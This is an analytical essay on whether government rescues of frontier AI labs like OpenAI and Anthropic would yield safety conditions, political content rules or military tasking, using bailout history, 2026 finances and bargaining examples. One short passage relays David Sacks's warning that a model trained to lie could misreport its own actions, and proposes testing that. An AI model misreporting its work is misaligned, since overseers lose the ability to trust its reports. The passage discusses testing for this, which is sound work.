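# Whether government rescues of AI companies would serve safety, politics or power

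## What a conditional rescue is, and how close AI companies are to one

A government rescue of a company, or bailout, is public support that keeps the company from failing. It may be a loan, a promise to repay the company's lenders, a purchase of shares, or relief from a legal duty. A rescue is conditional when the company accepts duties in return. In past rescues these duties were often commercial. Congress authorized loan guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler in 1979, for example, and in return Chrysler paid fees and gave the Treasury the right to buy its shares at a fixed price.

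A government that rescued a frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general AI models, could get more than fees in return. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government could require the lab to let outsiders test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. It could also dictate how the lab's chatbot answers questions about immigration, or put its engineers to work for an intelligence agency. Or it could rescue a lab because the owner is a friend of the president. People who study the question disagree about which of these things officials would do. Most of the debate is about the United States, where most of the labs are.

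How much a government can demand depends on how badly a company needs support it cannot get elsewhere. A lab that cannot pay next month's bill for computing power will accept nearly any conditions, while a lab with willing investors can turn the government down.

### Forms of rescue

The popular press uses "bailout" loosely. After the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, the legal scholar Cheryl Block defined it in *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992) as government assistance "designed or intended to assist enterprises facing financial distress and to prevent enterprise failure". Under this definition, a bailout is meant to prevent a distressed company from failing, whether or not it succeeds. An ordinary subsidy encourages some activity, and healthy companies can usually claim it too, as profitable firms do with the research tax credit.

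Block defined "financial distress" using a standard from the Justice Department's merger guidelines, under which a firm is failing if it probably cannot meet its financial obligations in the near future. The department tolerates an anticompetitive merger on that ground only if the firm is also unlikely to reorganize successfully in bankruptcy and has looked in good faith for a less harmful buyer without finding one.

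The simplest form of support is a direct loan, such as the short-term federal loans New York City received in 1975. With a loan guarantee, private lenders supply the money and the government pays only if the borrower defaults. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion this way and repaid it seven years before the final deadline, and the Treasury made $311.1 million by selling its share rights back to the company. Block still counts this as a bailout because the government took a risk that commercial lenders had refused. Their refusal also gave the government its leverage.

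When a government buys shares in a company, it becomes a part owner. Washington did this with General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG in the financial crisis of the late 2000s and, according to the news site SAN, said it would sell once the companies had stabilized. A golden share is a control right, a legal power over company decisions, that lets a government veto named decisions without owning much of the company. The United States obtained one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel took the company over, and can now veto plant closures there. A golden share brings the company no money itself, but a government could ask for one in exchange for any kind of support.

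A government can rescue a company by relieving it of legal duties, which may cost the treasury nothing at the time. One example is the merger exception for failing firms. If an AI lab ran out of money and a large rival offered to buy it, antitrust approval might be the entire rescue.

Block divided bailouts into overt and covert ones. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, which opposes any AI bailout, classes share purchases and loan guarantees as overt, and relief from taxes or other legal obligations as covert. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts*, Block has since pointed to new tax credits, generous readings of the rules by the tax authorities and support from the Federal Reserve as bailouts that escaped notice after 2008. In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block argued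 that indirect bailouts would probably continue even if Congress abolished overt ones.

Whether a rescue is overt or covert affects its conditions as well as its cost. An overt rescue normally produces a statute or a contract, and anyone who can read it can see what the company promised. Covert help often comes through a general rule or an agency's decision, which leaves no document to record a promise. A testing requirement is very hard to impose this way, because an outside tester needs written authority and access. Covert help can still come with an unwritten understanding that the company will help the president's party.

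Block wanted Congress to settle its bailout policy before a crisis, because legislators have little time to deliberate during one. She conceded that published rules could encourage companies to take risks because they expect to be rescued, a problem economists call moral hazard. The Commerce Department had objected to earlier proposals for guidelines for the same reason. No such policy restrained the rescues of 2008 and 2009. In *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, Casey and Posner (2015) credit those rescues with helping to end the financial crisis but criticize them as ad hoc and politicized.

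### Safety conditions and political conditions

A safety condition names a hazard of AI systems, and an independent party can check whether the company keeps to it. A political condition mainly serves the views, allies or electoral interests of those in office. Officials can describe almost any demand as a matter of safety, so their own label is poor evidence. Three questions do better:

- Does the condition name a hazard?
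- Can an outsider test whether the company complies?
- Would the government impose the same duty on a healthy company?

The least obvious question is whether officials would impose the same condition on healthy companies. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can do so whether or not its maker is solvent, so an official who believes in the danger ought to want the same rule for a solvent competitor. A demand is more suspicious if officials would make it only of a company that has no other source of money. But officials may be willing to impose more than they have managed to pass, and their willingness is what matters here. If a legislature is deadlocked over a testing law for all labs, a rescue may be the only chance the law's supporters have to require testing of any lab.

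Outside testing before release is one possible condition, and much depends on how it is worded. A clause saying the company "shall cooperate with safety testing" identifies no hazard, whereas one requiring an independent laboratory to measure how much a new model helps a novice break into computer networks does. Under the second clause, a third party can also check whether the company handed over the model on time and what the tests found. The reasoning for such a clause doesn't depend on the company being short of money. Its weakness is the choice of tester, because an agency that appoints the tester, keeps the results secret and can delay a release indefinitely can also pressure the company for reasons unrelated to computer networks.

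A rule of "ideological neutrality" is a content rule, a condition on what a model may or must say about contested political or social questions. Its defenders can argue that a chatbot with millions of users and a steady lean to one side might shift opinion. But the rule is hard to test. An outsider can put the same political questions to a model every month and count the answers, but someone must first decide which answers are neutral, and in a rescue that may well be the government that holds the loan. Federal purchasing rules already include a neutrality condition for the models that agencies buy, whatever the vendor's finances. That condition covers only the government's own copies, so it is much narrower than a rule for what the whole public reads.

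Priority access for the military is harder to classify. It is a form of security tasking, a condition that makes a company do military, intelligence or policing work or lift its own limits on such work. It serves a need of the state rather than addressing a hazard of the technology. Compliance is easy to define, as whether the armed forces got the new model and the computing capacity first, but hard for an outsider to observe if the contracts are secret. Yet the government can demand something similar of healthy companies, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers. Priority access therefore fails as a safety condition, but it is not plainly a political one either, because a later government of the other party might want it just as much.

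### From the "backstop" to the 5 percent stake

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company might pay for its data centers through an "ecosystem" of banks and private equity, and possibly a federal "backstop" or "guarantee". After the remark circulated, she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had made her point unclear. On November 6, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that others would replace any that failed, according to ProgramBusiness' *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout* (2025). He doubted that anyone had actually asked for a bailout, and said the administration would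 help by simplifying permits and power generation.

Friar had not described a bailout as Block defines it, because OpenAI was not in distress. Four months later, investors put $122 billion into it. The guarantee would have been an ordinary subsidy that made expansion cheaper for a growing company. But if a borrower with a guarantee later fails, the government owes the lenders money on terms it agreed to in good times. Block similarly writes that the true bailout of the savings and loans was arguably the deposit insurance that Congress had created half a century earlier. A government that wanted safety conditions in exchange for a guarantee would therefore have to ask for them at the start.

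Sacks's argument is a good one against saving a single badly run lab. It has less force if several labs get into trouble together because investors have lost confidence in the industry. Some weeks after refusing a bailout, he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk recession. The Open Markets Institute takes this as an early hint of a bailout request, but it could as easily be an argument for faster permits.

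By mid-2026, discussion had turned to government ownership. Trump surprised some AI companies in June by raising the idea of government equity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. On July 2, news emerged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies each to give 5 percent of their equity to a public fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. SAN put OpenAI's share at nearly $43 billion, based on a valuation of $852 billion, and said the model was Alaska's oil-wealth fund. The talks were at an early stage, no other company had publicly agreed to join, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

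This was not a rescue either, since OpenAI would have given value to the public and received no cash for it. The federal stakes in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials, both from 2025, did bring the companies money, but SAN notes that neither was in danger of collapse and that neither deal includes a plan for the government to sell. Most of the recent American stakes are of this sort. They show what the government will ask of a company that can refuse, so they are weak evidence of what it would ask of one that can't. They might still affect a later rescue, since a government with a $43 billion stake in a lab would have a financial reason to keep the lab in business.

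### The labs' finances in late 2026

OpenAI spends far more than it earns and plans to continue. A company presentation seen by the Financial Times forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, while annual revenue rose from $36 billion to $350 billion. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), a Reuters dispatch from September, adds that OpenAI was on track to exhaust by 2028 the $122 billion it had raised in March. It also reports that Altman had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. On December 1 The Information reported that the company would burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, and that it expected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

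The two sets of figures come from different reports but are consistent. Subtracting $85 billion from the March money leaves about $37 billion at the end of 2027, which is less than another year's spending at that rate. About $193 billion of the five-year total would fall between 2028 and 2030, or about $64 billion a year, and new investors or lenders would have to supply nearly all of it.

Anthropic was the first of the two labs to go public. It listed on November 19, 2026, and raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026). In the same article, fund manager Dan Niles blames a price war between the labs for their losses. By his figures, they lost $7.9 billion combined in the second quarter and about $8.4 billion in the third.

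AI shares fell sharply the day after the listing. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs depend on, lost 14 percent, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index 5.3 percent and the broader S&P 500 3.7 percent. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value since its peak on October 6. Anthropic closed at $88.91, not far above its offer price of $83. In *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*, analysts and investors told Weinberg that OpenAI and other AI companies might find it harder to go public, and that even established firms could struggle to raise money to expand.

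Anthropic's shares dropped below the offer price the following week and then recovered to more than $100 on November 30, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. The S&P 500 ended the month down about 3 percent and the Nasdaq almost 4 percent, which was bad for shareholders but far from a closed capital market.

No government is known to have rescued a frontier lab as of December 4, 2026. Campaigners were still trying to prevent a bailout. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the sell-off, urged Democrats to reject public funds for the industry in advance. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported that some critics already use the word "bailout" for Trump's intervention to restore Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia.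 However, Nvidia is a supplier to the labs, and it had just published strong earnings.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate had passed and the House had yet to vote on in late November, a covert bailout. They concede that the bill contains no explicit language charging taxpayers for a rescue, but argue that it would write the industry's energy preferences into law and speed up data center construction, at a time when the White House was also urging agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Both authors campaign against AI bailouts, and Scherer wrote the Open Markets report. Under Block's definition, the bill is a bailout only if its purpose is to save companies in distress, and easier permits would help a thriving data center builder at least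 as much as a failing one. If the industry's finances worsened, the same measures would look more like a rescue, and the government would have granted them without any safety condition.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a failing firm by the Justice Department's standard at the end of 2026. OpenAI's cash was due to last until about 2028, Anthropic had just raised more than $81 billion from its listing, and Google DeepMind can draw on its parent, Alphabet. OpenAI is the most exposed of the three because its plan depends on outsiders funding its losses to the end of the decade. In early December it was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report that draws on Reuters. But a company that can still raise money, even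 on worse terms than it had hoped for, has little reason to accept a government's conditions.

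## The case for using a rescue to win safety commitments

Labs have already promised many of the safety measures that a government might demand in a rescue, but they can withdraw those promises. A loan contract is harder to escape. If it requires a lab to let outsiders test its models and the lab refuses, the government can go to court. Supporters of a conditional rescue want to use a lab's need for money to turn its promises into contractual obligations.

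### Promises that labs can withdraw

A lab can easily take back a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no such pledge. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also sets public safety goals and grades itself on them, but calls the goals "not hard commitments". By May 26, it had revised the policy three more times.

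Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. A board member contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. Someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning can still conclude that a voluntary pledge is weak, because the company gave this one up before the pressure it feared had arrived.

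The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, is no firmer. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The agreement is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding" and its measures may later become law. There is also no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could hire a lenient auditor without breaking its word.

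Attempts to introduce stricter federal rules have repeatedly fallen short. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit models for government review 30 days before release, whereas an earlier draft required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House then declined to publish the framework for evaluating the models, and that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, written before the midterm elections, Hashim expected a federal AI bill to stall because House Democrats opposed it and Republican leaders were skeptical.

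But the government has some power over labs that don't need its money. GovAI points out that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In June, according to Fortune, the federal government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then let them return after working with the company to strengthen security. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Officials didn't need it to be desperate for money, because they had a law that covered the case. A rescue would give the government the most additional power where no such law exists, for instance over testing a model before release or stopping a training run.

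### A bargaining example

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a lab will run out of cash next month. If the government rescues it without conditions, its owners will keep shares worth $40 billion. If nobody rescues it, a bankruptcy court will oversee the sale of its computers, contracts and software, and the owners will have $5 billion left after paying the creditors. The unconditional rescue is worth $35 billion more to them than bankruptcy, so they will accept any set of conditions that lowers the value of their shares by up to that amount.

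More generally, if *R* is what the owners keep in an unconditional rescue and *L* is what they can get without the government, they will accept conditions with a total cost *C* as long as

*C* ≤ *R* − *L*.

The $35 billion is the most the owners would give up to get the rescue loan. The government doesn't receive that amount, and the loan itself might be any size.

Suppose a rescue would leave an AI company's owners with $40 billion before any safety conditions, and the government wants three. Outside testing before each release would delay sales and cost the owners $6 billion. Better protection for the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, would cost $4 billion. A duty to stop training whenever a required safeguard is missing would cost $15 billion. The owners accept all three because the total, $25 billion, is less than they would lose by refusing the rescue. If private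 investors had offered a deal that left the owners with $38 billion, the owners would have had only $2 billion to lose by turning the government down, and would have refused even the $4 billion condition.

A buyer also limits the conditions the government can impose. If a large technology company offers the owners $25 billion for the lab, they will accept conditions that cost them at most $15 billion, which is enough for testing and security but not for the stop-training rule as well. Such an offer could easily be made. Commenters on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an online essay written when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, suggested that Microsoft might absorb a failed OpenAI. One also pointed out that labs can cut their training spending quickly, and that a crash would leave a glut of cheap computing power. A lab might then survive on its existing products until investors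 returned. The government has the leverage in the example only if the lab has no buyer and cannot save itself by shrinking.

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge also applies to a rescue, because a rescue binds only one company. If the rescued lab has to stop training and its competitors don't, the competitors may move ahead with weaker safeguards. This objection applies less to testing and security requirements, which slow the lab down less. Anthropic has also adopted some commitments that take effect only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A competitor's legal duty would give Anthropic more confidence than a voluntary policy would, though one bound competitor would hardly be enough.

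### Nationalization and smaller public claims

The boldest proposal is for the government to take over the labs. Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the two companies may never earn a lasting profit, because each model is expensive to train, loses its value within months and competes with free models that are nearly as good. But the labs employ talented people, and many users depend on their products. Schneier and Sanders want the government to "catch the companies as they fall" if investors give up on them.

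Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like the national laboratories, under congressional oversight. The data centers would become regulated utilities, often locally or regionally owned. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would move toward civil service levels. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs and that Congress manages a $200 billion research portfolio.

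Their safety argument is mainly about competition. Both labs were founded by people who feared what commercial developers would do, but according to the proposal, both then gave in to the same market incentives. A public lab would not need ever larger training runs to impress investors, and could limit them according to their cost and public benefit. It could also aim for useful systems instead of machines that replace people. These are reasons to expect more caution from a public lab, but the proposal has no specific test that a dangerous model must pass. It also assumes that the market has rejected the companies, but Anthropic's record public offering in November suggests otherwise.

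Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that a public bailout of AI should mean public ownership, so that the government doesn't repeat the mistakes of 2008. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants the state to own much less. Under his plan, companies that benefit from public computing power, defense contracts or similar support would give the state a small non-voting stake, held in a separate public fund, and accept public duties, including model-safety testing, research access and cheap computing for universities. Kalash opposes any automatic rescue and doesn't want a public stake to become "a backdoor bailout". But where the state puts in money or infrastructure, he wants it to negotiate protections such as warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and to have a third party hold a copy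 of the safety documentation in escrow.

Schneier and Sanders would wait until an AI company's owners had lost nearly everything and then replace them. Kalash would bargain earlier, while the owners still had something to protect. His approach gives the government a smaller claim on the company but also works for companies that never fail.

### Whether a crash would open the way for safety rules

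Some people see a crash as an opportunity but don't want a rescue. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would weaken the labs politically: their executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn on them, and people who wanted restrictions would face less resistance. The essay calls for organizing a broad movement in advance. In the example, such a movement could help the government hold out for stricter conditions, but it might just as well demand that the government let the lab fail.

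In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, opposes bailing out AI firms but says that any relief should bring equal public benefits, such as shares for the government. Like Block, he wants Congress to prepare before a crisis. He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after 2008 partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a professor, had already proposed such an agency in a journal article. Other large ideas, such as postal banking, came up about five years after the crisis, too late to shape the response. The example supports having a plan ready, but Congress created the bureau by ordinary legislation, so it isn't evidence that a government can extract reforms from a company in exchange for money.

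The policy writer Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects a crash to hurt the cause of AI safety. Advocates of rules against catastrophic risks gained credibility by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people expected. Policymakers who saw share prices collapse might decide that the advocates had been wrong, even if the technology kept improving. Leicht advises them to keep quiet for a while after a crash, but anyone hoping to shape a rescue would have to speak up then. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* largely concedes the point, predicting that at the bottom of the slump people would ridicule talk of powerful AI. This is a serious problem for the rescue strategy, because the government would have the most leverage over a lab just when its officials were least inclined to think the lab's models dangerous.

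### Leverage without a fixed purpose

The owners in the example care what a condition costs them, whatever its purpose. After accepting safety conditions that cost them $25 billion, they would still accept other conditions that cost another $10 billion. They would agree to a rule on how the chatbot discusses immigration, for example, even if it lost them $1 billion in business. A government with no interest in safety could ask for that rule alone.

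Ramzanali would settle the terms early. Legislators who draft conditions before they know which lab will need money have less chance to tailor them to a friend or an enemy. But the people preparing for a crash don't all want the same things. Ramzanali's eight groups of reforms include prosecuting fraud, protecting workers and banning business models based on surveillance. None is specifically about dangerous model abilities, although the AI regulator he proposes could take on the subject. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that science-fiction fears distract policymakers from the bubble. If people with that view write the terms, a rescue could win valuable public benefits without adding any safety tests.

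Kalash would deny the state any special power over what models say. He wants rules on content, safety and liability to come from laws that apply to every company, enforced by independent regulators and courts. That would be a good defense against political conditions, but it would give up some of the leverage over safety, since a general law needs a majority in Congress whether or not a lab is failing. His plan would keep some of that leverage because he would still require testing from a company in return for public support.

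Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight of the public labs. They want models "aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits", but they name no hazard in that standard, and an outsider would struggle to test whether a model meets it. Congress could order a public lab to run strict safety tests under this standard, but officials would have nearly as much room to dictate a model's political answers.

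### When the government cannot afford a failure

The example so far assumes that the owners get $5 billion if they refuse, but they may expect the government to give in and rescue them anyway. If they put the probability of an unconditional rescue at *p*, refusing is worth 40*p* + 5(1 − *p*) billion dollars to them, and the most they will give up falls to 35(1 − *p*) billion. That is $17.5 billion if they think the chance is even. If they think it is 80 percent, it is $7 billion, which covers little more than testing before release.

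This resembles the Open Markets Institute's account of 2008, in which officials gave distressed firms money on extremely favorable terms because they feared that inaction would wreck the economy. A lab has a reason to encourage the same fear during the boom before a crash. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains from seeming too important to fail even if it never needs a bailout, because the impression reassures investors and makes it harder for a government to withdraw its support.

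A government could probably let one lab fail. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI and Anthropic can't suffer a bank run, because they don't hold the public's deposits. Leicht adds that governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, and that OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in a state that matters little in presidential elections. Much of the money in AI consists of commitments to build things that don't exist yet, and other companies could use the existing data centers. He also expects a bailout to be unpopular.

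Sacks and other, unnamed officials have also ruled out a backstop in advance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). But they did so while no lab was failing, and their refusal is itself a voluntary commitment. A frightened government could drop it as easily as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

The replies are much weaker if the whole industry is in trouble, because the owners would then have good reason to expect help whatever terms they refused. Ramzanali describes chipmakers, cloud companies and labs that own parts of one another, so a problem at one could spread quickly to the rest. Ramzanali also cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could destroy over $20 trillion in household wealth. Leicht himself finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail and the rest of the industry survive.

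Schneier and Sanders's plan suggests a way around this. A government may need a lab's models, staff and data centers, but it doesn't need the lab's shareholders. In the example, the government could let the company enter bankruptcy and buy the business for slightly more than other bidders would pay. The owners would still get about $5 billion, and the service would continue. Ramzanali similarly wants the government to acquire stranded data centers cheaply and turn them into a public cloud. The government could then credibly threaten to let the owners fail, even when it couldn't credibly threaten to let the lab disappear. This depends on the employees staying, though, and Schneier and Sanders would let those dissatisfied with civil service pay leave.

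### After the company repays

A condition in a loan agreement normally lasts as long as the loan. Suppose the $25 billion cost of the conditions to the lab's owners is spread evenly over ten years. After two years the lab has recovered, and a bank offers to refinance the government's loan for an extra $3 billion. The owners accept, because the remaining eight years of conditions would cost them $20 billion. The government has obtained two years of safety measures, which cost the owners $5 billion. This is a realistic prospect for a company that recovers, since Chrysler also repaid early.

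The government could prevent this by setting duties at the start that last ten years even if the company repays. The owners would agree, because $25 billion is still less than the $35 billion they would lose without the rescue. But the duties would be harder to enforce after repayment. While the loan is outstanding, the government can threaten to demand its money back. Afterward, it needs some other penalty for a breach, and officials who still want to impose it.

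Shares last longer than loans because the company doesn't have to pay them back. The Treasury paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025, and by the following spring the stake was worth roughly $36 billion, according to GeekWire. But Kalash's stake would carry limited or no voting rights, so it would give the public a share of the profits without the power to require a test. A large stake could also discourage enforcement. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) warns that companies expect to gain more from favorable policies than they give up in shares, because the government will want to protect its investment.

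Full public ownership avoids the repayment problem, since there is no loan to pay off. With a loan, Kalash's escrow requirement is one of the few conditions that could keep some of its value after repayment. If the lab has deposited its safety documentation with a third party, and the contract lets the third party keep it, the lab can't take it back by repaying the loan. Published test results and security improvements the lab has already made would also remain. The deposited documents would go out of date as the lab released new models, but a regulator could still use them to write rules for the whole industry.

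## The case that an elected government may set political and security terms

Officials who make political or military demands of an AI company usually describe them as the ordinary business of an elected government. They argue that voters chose them, not the company's executives. By this reasoning, a government that lends a failing lab billions of dollars may tell it to serve the armed forces or remove a slant from its chatbot, just as it may tell it to test its models. So far officials have mostly argued this way about healthy companies, in a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's model Claude and in an order about "woke" answers from the models that federal agencies buy. But the reasoning applies at least as well to a company that depends on public money.

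### Elected officials and company executives

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and decisions to kill made by AI alone. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing the company to drop these limits, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told reporters that he would not let one company set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives" (statement reposted as *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Leamer (2026), who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argued in a newspaper column that those responsible for the use of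 force, unlike private contractors, answer to voters.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, told Fortune (2026) that the alternative to elected governments setting the terms is a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) relays Luckey's more practical argument that even a harmless-sounding contract term, such as "you cannot target innocent civilians", requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that a supplier that shares in those decisions is helping to make policy. Anthropic's general usage policies illustrate the difficulty. Breaking Defense quotes a ban on tracking a person's location without consent, including for "battlefield management applications". The ban covers foreigners as well as Americans, and an army could hardly get consent from the enemy soldiers it wants to track.

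Wiblin answers that Luckey confuses the idea that elected leaders should control the military with the idea that a company must work on whatever those leaders want. Wiblin associates the second idea with China and North Korea. He accepts that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and found an easier supplier, but he objects that it instead labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and so threatened its business with other customers. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. A poll does not have the force of law, but this one makes it hard to claim that the public supports the Pentagon's position.

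Wiblin's objection to retaliation is much weaker in a rescue, because a government that declines to lend leaves the lab's owners where they would have been without an offer. The case for state terms is therefore stronger in a rescue than in the original dispute, unless the government helped cause the lab's distress, for instance by scaring off its customers.

### Neutrality as a correction

The case for content rules begins with the claim that developers have already put politics into their models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives two examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Output from another said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, adds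 a third example, a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races.

These are isolated outputs, so they don't show how common such answers are or whether current models lean the same way. They do support the more modest claim that a developer's choices affect what a model says about contested subjects. Anthropic publishes a document of the values it builds into Claude. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Michael attacked the document as an attempt to impose "corporate laws" on Americans. If somebody has to choose a model's values, a defender of content rules can ask why it should be the company.

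One answer is that officials have politics too. At the signing, Trump promised to deal only with AI of "strict impartiality", but as Michigan Public (2025) reported, the order defines partisan bias as diversity programs, critical race theory and "transgenderism", all ideas of the left. The digital rights group EFF concluded that the order pushes companies to make their models conform to the administration's ideology. A defender could reply that the list names the biases that existed at the time. But a company that wanted to avoid trouble would still infer from the list that it was safer to err to the right.

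The order also gives only limited support to a content rule in a rescue, because it says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models outside its own purchases. Defenders of a rule for a rescued lab's public chatbot would have to argue that the loan makes the whole company a government purchase.

David Sacks, who designed the order with another White House adviser, has since offered a safety argument for neutrality. "If you teach the AI to lie", he said in a podcast interview, it can also lie "about what it's doing", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*. That is a specific hazard, and an outside laboratory could test for it by giving a model a task and comparing the model's account of its work with the record. But the test would measure deception whatever the model's politics, and would not require counting its answers about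 immigration. If Sacks is right, a government that made a lab train its model to repeat official falsehoods would create the same danger.

### Security as a form of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for a state-led AI project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that machines far more capable than people would decide the military balance with China, and that a startup could not protect them from foreign spies or be trusted to control them. On this reasoning, a government that takes charge of a lab reduces the danger from AI, because the worst outcome is a hostile state building such machines first.

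Michael's argument is about nearer threats. According to The Republic, the military was trying to give armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy because rivals like China could do the same, and he came to see Anthropic's limits as an irrational obstacle. He asked what a base should do if a drone swarm approached faster than a human could react. If the answer is an automatic defense, a rule that a person must approve each shot could get people on the base killed.

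Security can be a form of safety in the everyday sense. A rescue condition that requires a lab to protect its model weights from theft serves both aims, and an outsider can check whether the lab meets it. But a condition can also make the country safer from China while leaving the lab's models as dangerous as before. Giving the armed forces first access to new models is one example, and the hurry to deliver a model may leave less time to test it.

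The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* criticizes Anthropic for merging the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. If American officials treat the two as one, Beijing will see each safety standard as a way to exclude China and will pull its own labs closer to the state. That could make both countries less safe. On this argument, a lead could still be worth having, but officials should count China's response as a drawback.

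### Terms without a statute

If spending taxpayers' money gives the government a right to set terms, that right belongs first to Congress, which decides how the federal government may spend the money. Congress authorized the bank rescue fund of 2008. The Trump administration has acquired or announced stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, largely through deals the executive negotiated itself. According to The UnPopulist's *Donald J. Trump*, the White House had wanted a sovereign wealth fund, found that it would need Congress, and instead built a portfolio one company at a time. In Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, analysts said that many of the deals rest on "untested legal authority".

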